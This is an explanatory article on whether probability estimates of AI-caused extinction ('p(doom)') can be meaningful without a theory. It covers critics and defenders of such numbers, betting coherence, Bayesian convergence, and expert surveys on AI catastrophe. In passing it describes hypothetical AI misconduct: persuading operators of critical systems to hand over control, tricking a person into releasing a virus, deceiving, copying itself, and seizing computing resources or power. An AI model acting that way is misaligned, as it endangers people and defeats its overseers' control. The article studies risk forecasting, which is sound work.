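# Can probability estimates of advanced AI risk be meaningful without an established theory?

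## The claim that AI risk estimates rest on speculation

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The expression reportedly goes back to a programmer in Boston in 2009, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*. AI developers and people who study AI's dangers have exchanged such estimates for years, but they disagree about whether the estimates mean anything. No tested theory exists from which to calculate one.

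That disagreement reached the general public in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed him and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

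The claim was narrower than many retellings of it. Hubinger gave his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out, and he rated the risk from existing models as low. He was worried about future systems that improve themselves. MyJoyOnline noted that he did not explain how such systems would wipe people out. The original timeframe, "within the next decade", runs to about 2036, but The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) credited the "whistleblower" with a forecast of more than 10% by 2030. Coxon's widely quoted warning about the end of the decade included no percentage, so that forecast combined two people's statements. Applying the same probability to four years instead of ten makes the yearly risk about two and a half times as high.

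Estimates of the risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton told CNN that anyone who produces such a probability is just making a wild guess. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford asks what a sensible estimate would even look like.

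Several commentators argue that estimates of AI extinction risk rest on speculation. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) complains that a percentage from the head of a research team sounds like an expert's finding. Gold writes that epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, while estimates of AI extinction have no such basis. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Hubinger's estimate of "a bit over 10%" is hard to disprove, because it gives a nearly 90% chance that humanity will be alive in 2036. A single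 day's weather can't disprove a 10% chance of rain either, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts, and anyone can check them against how often it rained.

Some of the disagreement arises because people interpret p(doom) estimates differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

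### Induction, deduction and judgment

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is the fullest version of the complaint, and it predates the controversy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor published it in July 2024. They reissued it in autumn 2026 because they considered the new estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a probability carries no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a sensible reader would ask for the evidence. They know of only three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic: induction, deduction and subjective judgment.

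Induction means arguing from past cases. A car insurer counts accidents among drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age and with the same kind of car. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the event being forecast. The frequency of accidents among them is the base rate. If 40 out of 1,000 such drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 4% a year. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* gives a rougher example, dividing the world's yearly road deaths, more than a million, by its eight billion people to get about 0.01%. That figure isn't any one person's exact risk, but readers can check how it was calculated.

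Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that choosing a reference class always takes some judgment. They borrow an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying forecasters. A Greek exit from the euro seemed unprecedented in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these because none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the questions the forecast depends on. They call the difference from Tetlock's cases one of degree, which leaves room to argue about how much a poor reference class can still inform an estimate.

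Deduction starts from a theory of how the outcome comes about. HuffPost Greece calculates that a ticket in the British National Lottery has about a 1 in 4.9 chance of winning a prize, and so a 79.6% chance of winning nothing. Anyone who knows the rules of the game could calculate both numbers without ever having seen a draw. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable model of the world from which to calculate AI risk.

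The remaining option is subjective judgment, where the forecaster states a number and asks others to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this is an independent source of knowledge. They argue that a person's judgment has to draw on past cases or on some model, even if the person cannot say which, so relying on judgment only spares the forecaster from explaining the estimate. Without past cases or a model, in their view, the number has no basis.

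The argument depends mostly on this step, which needs a further premise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that intuition can contain real inductive and deductive reasoning that a forecaster can't put into words, which is why a doctor's hunch about a patient may be valuable. So they have to show that hunches about AI extinction contain very little such reasoning. Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run questions). The participants' estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Their written reasons are stronger evidence, because they used no quantitative model for the step from powerful AI to disaster. Instead they offered stories in which an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might look for resources in space and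 leave the Earth alone. A record of past success would be another reason to trust someone's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating the probability of very rare events.

### What a theory supplies: asteroid impact

One risk of human extinction does come with a respectable calculation. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to wreck civilisation, so a simple count of past cases gives zero. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how astronomers get further:

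1. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, which gives a reliable frequency for each size.
2. The frequency falls in a regular way as the energy of the impact rises. A model of that relationship extends the line to impacts larger than any on record.
3. Researchers work out separately how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. They combine data from nuclear weapons tests with some physical assumptions to find what it would take to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin the world's agriculture.
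4. The extended line, read at that threshold, gives the rate of catastrophic impacts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an impact of one unit of energy happens once a year, that each tenfold rise in energy makes impacts eight times rarer, and that catastrophe begins at a million units. A million is six tenfold steps up, so such an impact should happen about once in 8⁶ years, or roughly once in 262,000 years. The chance in any one century is then about 1 in 2,600. Someone who doubts the result can identify whether they doubt the count of small impacts, the factor of eight, or the threshold, and see how changing it affects the answer. If the true factor is ten, for example, the interval becomes a million years.

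The asteroid calculation combines induction with deduction. The counts come from observation, and physics justifies extrapolating them to a range where there are no observations. There are also observations of smaller AI harms. Shendruk reports that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,600 cases of harm or near harm, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a fraud in which criminals used faked footage of Canada's prime minister. But nobody knows how much rarer AI accidents become as they get ten times worse, and nobody has shown that a road accident and the loss of control over a superintelligent system lie on the same curve. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. He sees an advantage in this because people can observe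 the smaller losses, which might reveal something about the larger ones. That connection is so far a conjecture for AI, whereas physics supports it for asteroids.

Scaling laws, the closest thing this field has to a law, relate an AI model's performance to the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the amount of its training data. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the writer Scott Alexander recalls arguing in 2022 that larger models would get over the simple arithmetic mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, and they did. This successful prediction weakens any claim that nothing about AI's future is predictable. But a forecast of how capable a system will be doesn't establish whether people will be able to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same objection to attempts to forecast human-level AI from the computing power of the brain. Those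 attempts assume that an AI would need about as many computations as a brain does, and then guess that number. Even if both assumptions were right, they would have no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

AI risk also has no equivalent of the dust calculation. Experts have informed opinions about whether an AI could get a deadly virus made and released, but no one has measured this mechanism. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that he found it very easy to imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing such a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thought that an automated attempt would more likely fail, because the sequence, the temperature and the environment all have to be right.

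Some of those who take the danger most seriously are trying to develop the missing theory. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, who sits on its scientific advisory panel, says he agreed to join because he does not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that mathematicians could provide a better theoretical foundation for talking about the risk. He adds that a cut of 0.1% in the probability of extinction would save more than eight million lives in expectation, but knowing that the probability had fallen by that much would require the missing theory.

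### What the critics accept

In the preface to the 2026 reissue, Narayanan and Kapoor write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, so their conclusion is not an attack on forecasting itself. Narayanan also advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI. They do not accuse anyone of trying to mislead. They address the people who receive these probabilities, especially policymakers, who may mistake them for the output of a validated method.

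Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on ability tests or effects on the economy. Milestones arrive often enough for a forecaster to build a record. Their objection here is to how the milestones are defined. When they wrote in 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

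They largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with assigning a probability to a unique event. But they argue on empirical grounds that the present estimates of extinction from AI are unreliable and lack justification. Better evidence could in theory change that, though they do not expect it to.

Narayanan and Kapoor, too, think AI matters. They expect its impact to be on the scale of the industrial revolution, and AI is called transformative if it changes society about that much or more. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that this impact would unfold over decades, and he counted threats to humanity's existence among the valid things to worry about. A follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), says that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes.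 It cites with approval a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a large and frightening number when it is based on evidence from outbreaks and biology.

These arguments don't show that the risk from AI is small. If no method supports an estimate of 10%, no method supports 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the follow-up essay and suggest that the warnings of extinction are sincere but "simply wrong", which needs separate arguments. Their reason for examining high estimates more severely than low ones is the political principle that people who want to restrict others' freedom owe them a justification.

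Some other sceptics also accept numerical estimates. Gold grants that subjective probabilities can help people compare their beliefs and revise them in light of new information. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, written by a political scientist, accepts a percentage as long as everyone understands it as a degree of confidence and does not read it like lottery odds. Few people could defend an estimate of AI risk the way an astronomer defends a rate of impacts, but the astronomer's figure also rests on a chosen set of cases, a model and a few assumptions, all of which others can inspect. Which steps could give an estimate of AI risk that kind of meaning, and how far does each succeed?

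## What a probability can mean without a theory behind it

Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe could be claiming at least three different things. Philosophers disagree about what probability is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that the rival accounts may describe several distinct concepts. For estimates of AI risk, it helps to keep three tests of meaning apart:

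1. Coherence: the number expresses a belief that fits the person's other beliefs and guides their choices.
2. Track record: the number comes from a person or method whose earlier numbers matched what happened.
3. Convergence: the evidence pushes informed people towards similar numbers, whatever they believed at the start.

A weather service's forecast of rain passes all three tests. For events that have never happened, people usually converge on a probability by using a theory, as with large asteroid impacts. But a person can hold coherent beliefs, or build up a good forecasting record, without a theory.

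### Betting and coherence

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a belief by the bets a person considers fair. If a ticket pays $100 when some event happens and nothing otherwise, someone willing to either buy or sell it for $10 assigns the event a probability of 10%. This definition applies even if nothing like the event has ever happened before. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that de Finetti justified probability by the coherence of a person's beliefs, without assuming that events repeat.

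Coherence rules out some combinations of prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that the first AI disaster to kill a million people will happen within ten years. She gives 10% to it happening in that time through an engineered disease, 5% to it happening in some other way, and 12% to it happening at all. A bookmaker sells her tickets on the two routes for $10 and $5, and buys from her a ticket on the disaster happening by either route for $12.

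| Outcome within ten years | Disease ticket | Other-route ticket | Ticket she sold | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster through disease | +$90 | −$5 | −$88 | −$3 |
| Disaster in another way | −$10 | +$95 | −$88 | −$3 |
| No disaster | −$10 | −$5 | +$12 | −$3 |

She loses $3 whatever happens, because her 10% and 5% add up to 15%, but she said 12%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker could guarantee a loss like this for anyone whose prices break the rules of probability. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse: with suitable limits on which bets count, nobody can guarantee a loss for a person whose prices obey the rules.

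The two tickets she bought pay out in exactly the same cases as the one she sold, yet she valued the pair at $15 and the single ticket at $12. That inconsistency is a better explanation of what is wrong with her beliefs than the danger of losing money, because she can refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that someone could take the opposite side of each bet and guarantee her a profit. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency.

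Extinction is a special difficulty for the betting account of probability because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* concedes that a bet on an event nobody can verify can't reveal a person's probability for it, which makes the account incomplete. Other choices, such as Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, can still reveal something about a person's belief, though much less precisely than a betting price.

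Coherence is also easy to achieve. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is coherent if he gives survival 0.01%, and someone who reversed the two numbers would be just as coherent. A coherent estimate shows listeners what the speaker believes and which choices would fit those beliefs, but it doesn't give them a reason to agree.

### Knight and Keynes on what can't be measured

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability, which roughly match deduction, induction and subjective judgment. He thought some had a much better basis than others. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six, and an insurer can count how many similar buildings burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the circumstances are too unusual to group with enough others. Knight called this last kind an estimate. He used "risk" for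 measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the kind people can't measure.

Extinction from AI looks like a clear case of Knight's uncertainty, but Knight granted that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act. A manufacturer still has to decide, and treats the estimate like any other probability. Measurement mattered to Knight mainly because it allows people to pool risks. An insurer who covers thousands of buildings can turn unpredictable fires into a fairly steady yearly cost. Humanity can't pool extinctions, so even knowing the exact probability wouldn't provide this benefit.

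Knight also saw a way to bring estimates closer to statistics. If there are no similar factories to compare, an observer can group the manufacturer's past judgments and see how often they were right. This track-record test needs no earlier case of the event itself. Knight thought it worked only within narrow limits, partly because people judge well in some fields and badly in others. A good record on factories would therefore be weak evidence of good judgment about wars.

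John Maynard Keynes doubted that every probability has a number. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he sought to "limit, not extend" the popular belief that probability is measurable. According to a review by the philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), Keynes held that probabilities form separate series, and that people can directly compare only those in the same series. Two series may share a member, which allows some indirect comparisons, but even a single series may not support a consistent set of numbers. On this view, a person could judge that an AI catastrophe is more likely without safety research than with it, yet be unable to say whether it is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from a particular urn.

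Ramsey's betting method was partly an answer to Keynes. A person offered either a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens or one that pays $100 if the red ball is drawn has to pick one. An experimenter could change the share of red balls until the person has no preference, then treat that share as the person's probability of catastrophe. A follower of Keynes can reply that the experimenter has forced a choice and mistaken it for a belief the person already held. Both sides agree that people can produce numbers under pressure, but they disagree about whether the numbers measure anything.

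Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, listed the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention among the matters with no scientific basis for a calculable probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote. But he noted that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had weighed every outcome by its probability. Governments in 1937 had to decide whether to rearm without a scientific basis for estimating the chance of war, which came two and a half years later.

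Milton Friedman used that "as if" to argue for dropping Knight's distinction altogether. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he proposed to treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." His proposal is about how to describe choices, so at most it helps an estimate pass the coherence test. It doesn't address whether the numbers have any basis in evidence, which concerned Knight and Keynes more.

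### The growth of knowledge

A more radical objection comes from followers of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that the course of history depends partly on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance, because knowing a discovery means having already made it. So nobody can scientifically predict the parts of history that depend on those discoveries. The physicist David Deutsch uses this argument to distinguish between prediction, which follows from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. He points out that people in 1900 had not thought of the internet or nuclear power, which is different from considering them unlikely.

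Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on discoveries of this sort. Researchers might find a reliable way to control very capable systems, or invent a kind of AI to which today's worries don't apply. Popperians such as Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast Increments, consider a percentage for AI doom a prophecy. Masrani also denies that people need such numbers to make decisions. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he recommends proposing possible actions, criticizing them, repeating this roughly in proportion to the decision's importance, and then taking the action that best survives the criticism.

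The objection identifies a real source of ignorance, but it would rule out many forecasts that seem reasonable. Although the rate of asteroid impacts doesn't depend on human knowledge, the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity does, because people may learn to deflect one. Few would call that chance meaningless. Elections and wars also depend partly on what people learn, yet some forecasters predict them well. A Popperian could answer that little new knowledge appears in the few months that most such forecasts cover. That's plausible, but it makes the objection a matter of degree, weak for next month's vote and strong for a technology that hasn't been invented.

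Masrani's alternative has a gap too. Suppose two safety plans survive criticism, each protects against a different danger, and there is money for only one. He advises continuing to criticise them until only one remains, but a deadline may come first. It's also hard to criticise a safety plan without some view of how likely each danger is.

### Alexander's defence

The best-known reply to these objections is Scott Alexander's 2024 *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens over many trials, so one-off events have none. Alexander argues that nobody objects when a space engineer who has studied the rockets calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely". But the same phrase also describes reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take entirely new physics. Percentages distinguish such cases better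 than adverbs do, and a space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance.

Alexander disagrees with critics who complain that a precise number suggests knowledge the speaker doesn't have. He argues that a probability describes the balance between the outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it, and that listeners can ask about the evidence if they want to know. He gives 50% for heads with a fair coin, with a coin biased in an unknown direction, and with an unknown process, possibly not a coin at all, whose results someone has sorted into "heads" and "tails".

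Knight discussed a similar case, in which one man knows only that an urn holds red and black balls and another knows that three quarters are red. He agreed that the first man, if he had to bet, would treat the colours as equally likely. But Knight thought people's actions depend as much on their confidence in an estimate as on the estimate itself. Alexander's advice to ask works in conversation, but it doesn't help someone who reads "10%" in a headline.

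Alexander also argues that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that absurd, and he takes their reaction as proof that they know something, for instance that most technologies don't destroy the world. He is right that people have relevant knowledge, but the 50% is less neutral than it looks because it depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. An equally ignorant person who divided it into three (extinction, survival with superintelligent AI, and survival without it) would give extinction a one-third chance.

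Alexander's argument from track records is stronger. If Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, he writes, that number has properties that 38% lacks. Events that the team rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of impeachment. He adds that anyone with a philosophical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

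He then gives his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, which is 20%, and says that people should treat it like any other probability. This goes beyond his evidence. The 17% could be treated as a probability because Samotsvety had forecast many earlier questions whose outcomes are known, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. A participant in the online discussion *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* likewise argues that success in some domains leaves it very unclear how far to trust forecasts about superintelligence. Alexander admits that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

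Alexander also denies that numbers replace reasoning. He compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of catastrophe to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, since both refer the listener to an expert's reasons. His comparison doesn't account for how much climatologists agree. AI experts disagree widely, so a single expert's estimate carries less weight.

Chugg and Masrani's *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024) responds to all five of Alexander's arguments. They say they are not defending frequentism, so refuting it wouldn't settle the matter. The disagreement is about two separate questions, whether a probability can express a belief about a unique event and whether that probability is accurate. Alexander makes a good case that it can express a belief, but he doesn't show that anyone's estimate for AI extinction is accurate. His opponents give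 good reasons to doubt the accuracy of such estimates, but they don't explain how a government could choose between costly precautions without judging, at least roughly, how likely the dangers are.

### Whether evidence can force agreement

People who start with different probabilities often come to agree once they have seen enough evidence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this won't happen for AI catastrophe. The essay calls a probability canonical if, given the available evidence, it is stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks. The chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations bear directly on where asteroids are heading.

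The essay contrasts two outlooks on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die eventually. Yudkowsky mocked this with a parable in which superintelligence is an approaching asteroid. The essay uses the two men only as illustrations, and notes that Bostrom works through probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% rather than defending one. It claims that both outlooks fit the history of AI so far equally well, since either would lead people to expect that systems would have become more capable and humanity would still be here.

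Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes the consequence clear. In terms of odds it reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a sceptic gives the high-risk outlook a 1% chance of being correct and a worried person gives it 50%. If an observation is equally probable whether or not that outlook is correct, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither person's probability changes, however many such observations they make.

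The result is very different if each observation is three times as likely under the high-risk outlook:

| Independent observations | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 75% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 95.7% | 99.95% |

The sceptic needs seven observations to pass 90%. The gap between the two people first grows, from 49 percentage points to about 82 after two observations, and then shrinks. So a wide disagreement today doesn't prove that the evidence is useless, since it could be an early stage of convergence. But this calculation assumes the observations are independent, and seven test results from the same AI model might amount to little more than one. If the evidence were weaker, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the sceptic would need 72 observations to pass 90%.

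Averaging over many models of the future doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the high-risk models give an 80% chance of catastrophe and the low-risk models 1%. The worried person, who gives each group equal weight, gets an average of 40.5%. The sceptic, who gives the high-risk models only about 1% of the weight, gets 1.8%. The essay's author attributes these different weights to the concepts people start with, which work like programming languages. A future that takes one line to describe in one language may need a long program in another. A standard way of setting starting probabilities halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit its description needs, so ten extra bits would cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The length of the program needed to translate between the two languages limits how far the estimates can differ, but nobody has measured that length for real views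 about AI.

Some evidence may even move people's estimates further apart. If a new model discovered many unknown security flaws in software, one person might see this as a sign that capabilities are advancing faster than control, while another might see it as a warning that will lead governments to regulate before anything worse happens. If both started with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the first doubled the odds while the second halved them, they would end up at 33% and 11%.

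One commenter on the essay thought this far too pessimistic. The commenter imagined intelligent aliens who see a moon-sized object heading straight for their planet, which has never suffered an impact. They wouldn't call their probability of extinction unknowable, because they could apply what they know about physics. The commenter argued that we likewise already have plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. People who disagree about AI doom defend their views with claims about how these things work, and others can check those claims. In the commenter's view, a perfectly patient reasoner could resolve the dispute with the evidence available today.

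The essay's author replied that the aliens agree on how collisions work, whereas people disagree about the mechanism for AI. Even a lot of data doesn't help unless the rival views predict different data. The author conceded that one view may predict some developments more accurately than the other. But people can revise the parts of a view that fail and keep its conclusion about catastrophe, and once both views fit everything observed, the likelihood ratio returns to 1.

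This reply assumes much of what it needs to prove. If one view predicted events correctly in advance and the other had to be repeatedly revised afterwards, the evidence favours the first. The author also writes that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's starting beliefs intact. That can't be true of a view that gives, for example, a 10% chance of catastrophe every decade, because it implies about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. The claim holds for a view on which the danger begins only with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, because the years before then don't test that view. So the argument is strongest against warnings that give no date or intermediate steps.

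As a remedy, the author proposes that opponents agree beforehand on an observable event that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and on what they would conclude from it. Suppose this event has a 30% chance of happening within five years under the high-risk outlook and a 10% chance under the low-risk one. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3. If it doesn't, the ratio is about 0.78, and the worried person drops from 50% to 44%. Five years without the event would therefore also be evidence, though weaker than the event itself.

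That remedy works only if people could recognise the catastrophe. Some definitions of existential risk refer to a "permanent loss of humanity's potential". The essay's author objects that no finite stretch of history can establish that a loss is permanent, since humanity might still recover later. Asking whether a given number of people will die by a given date avoids this difficulty.

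## Defining the event, the date and the conditions

Forecasters who do ask about deaths by a given date have chosen very different numbers of deaths and very different dates. People use "doom" or "catastrophe" for at least five events:

- human extinction, the subject of Hubinger's estimate
- the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within a few years
- a permanent loss of control, in which people may survive but AI systems hold the power
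- a million deaths
- a financial loss above a set amount, such as $100 billion

Extinction would include the death of 10% of humanity, which would include a million deaths, so a coherent person can't think extinction is more likely than either of the other two outcomes. Loss of control doesn't fit on this scale, because AI systems could take over governments and most of the economy without killing many people. Someone who expects that could give a low probability of extinction and a high p(doom).

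### Two surveys that seem to disagree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reported that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that a different panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

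The MIT and Queensland team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed the three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The highest average probability of catastrophic harm, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and spreading copies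 of itself.

The other figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The ninth survey (Wave 9) ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and also included superforecasters. Its questions covered two sizes of AI disaster, according to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

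| | Delphi study | LEAP, smaller event | LEAP, larger event |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | More than 10% of people die within five years |
| Cause | Each of 24 risks separately | Any AI-driven event | AI directly |
| Deadline | September 2030 | End of 2050 | 2030 |
| Condition | No additional measures against AI risks | None | None |
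| Experts' answer | Average of 10% or more for 18 risks | Median of 62% | Median of 0.3% |

The 62% forecast covers twenty more years than the 0.3% forecast, but the panel also estimated when the 62% event, the smaller of the two disasters, would happen. If it happens at all, the experts gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance overall (62% × 25%) by that date. So the same panel, in the same weeks, gave roughly 15% to one AI disaster and 0.3% to another over almost the same period. That fiftyfold difference comes almost entirely from how the events were defined.

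The 15% is also close to many of the Delphi study's figures. Each Delphi figure covers a single risk, while LEAP's smaller event can have any AI-related cause and needs only 50 deaths, so the similar figures suggest that the Delphi experts were more worried. But the Delphi experts could also count political harms, and their study reported the mean answer, which a few very high answers could raise, while LEAP reported the median.

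Combining deaths and money in one threshold makes the answers harder to interpret. The Delphi study pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. LEAP's smaller event pairs 50 deaths with the same $100 billion, or $2 billion per death. The scale that the Forecasting Research Institute uses on the dashboard of AI forecasts Harford described equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. At that last rate, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, far fewer than the million in the same Delphi category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

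Losses might reach the financial threshold without a disaster. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, but ordinary fraud could still add up to a "catastrophic" total. LEAP rules this out by asking about a single event.

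Press coverage omitted most of these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The experts had estimated the chance that such capabilities would cause catastrophic harm, not the chance that AI would gain them, and the harm could be purely financial.

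Adding the 18 risks together would also be a mistake. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one because the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

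### What the date changes

LEAP's median expert gave the larger catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The total rises mainly because the later dates cover more years, while the yearly risk hardly changes. The added risk averages about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% a year from then until 2050 and 0.06% a year after that.

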